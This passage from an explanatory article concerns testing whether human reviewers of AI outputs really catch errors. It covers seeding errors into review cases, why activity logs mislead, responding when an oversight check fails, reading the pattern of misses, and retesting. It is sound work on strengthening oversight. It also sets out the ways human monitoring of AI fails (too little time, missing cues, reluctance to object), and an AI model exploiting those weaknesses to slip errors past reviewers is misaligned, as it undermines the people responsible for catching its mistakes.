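Activity logs are especially easy to misread. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time may have gone on the repair. But typing rate and mouse movement did not differ, and the successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, when they may have been reading or thinking. Monitoring software that counts time without typing as idle would have scored them lower.

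Records are most useful for deciding where to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* recommends a similar compromise between checklists, which take few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which take many. An organisation can start with the checklist and run an experiment where the answers are unclear. An insurer with 40 review teams might plant errors in the cases sent to the five teams with the fastest approvals, and to a few others chosen at random in case the records are misleading.

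### What to do when a test fails

When a check fails, the organisation should stop relying on it at once, even if the cause is not yet known. It can reduce the system's output, hold the riskiest actions until a second person has reviewed them, or go back to the old procedure for a while.

The company also has to review past decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a day and the company believed its reviewers caught 90 of them. If the test shows that they catch 60, then 30 more errors a day than the company thought have been getting through, or 1,800 over 60 working days. The company can't recheck every decision, but it can recheck the ones that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

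The pattern of misses helps to find the cause. A low catch rate with almost no false alarms suggests that reviewers are reluctant to object, perhaps because objecting gets them into trouble. If they miss many errors and also reject many good outputs, they can't tell good outputs from bad ones. When everyone misses the same type of error, the evidence may not be on the screen. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a basic question about any monitoring job is whether the overseer can detect the relevant cues at all. Misses that cluster late in the day suggest that reviewers have too many cases.

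Another useful comparison is to give the same reviewers similar seeds without the AI's answer. If they catch far more, they have the skill and the AI's answer is misleading them. If they do just as badly, they need training, or the job should go to different people.

The company should then change one thing and test again with new seeds, since reviewers will remember the old ones. Showing people what they missed is an easy change to try first. The participants in the coding study nearly doubled their success rate after seeing their first results, although practice could explain some of that. Even after a pass, the company needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes, or when the staff or their workload changes substantially.

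If the second test also fails, the company should assess the system as if nobody were checking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an approver without the skill, information or time to decide "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". A system that would be too dangerous to run without reviewers is still too dangerous if its reviewers miss the errors.
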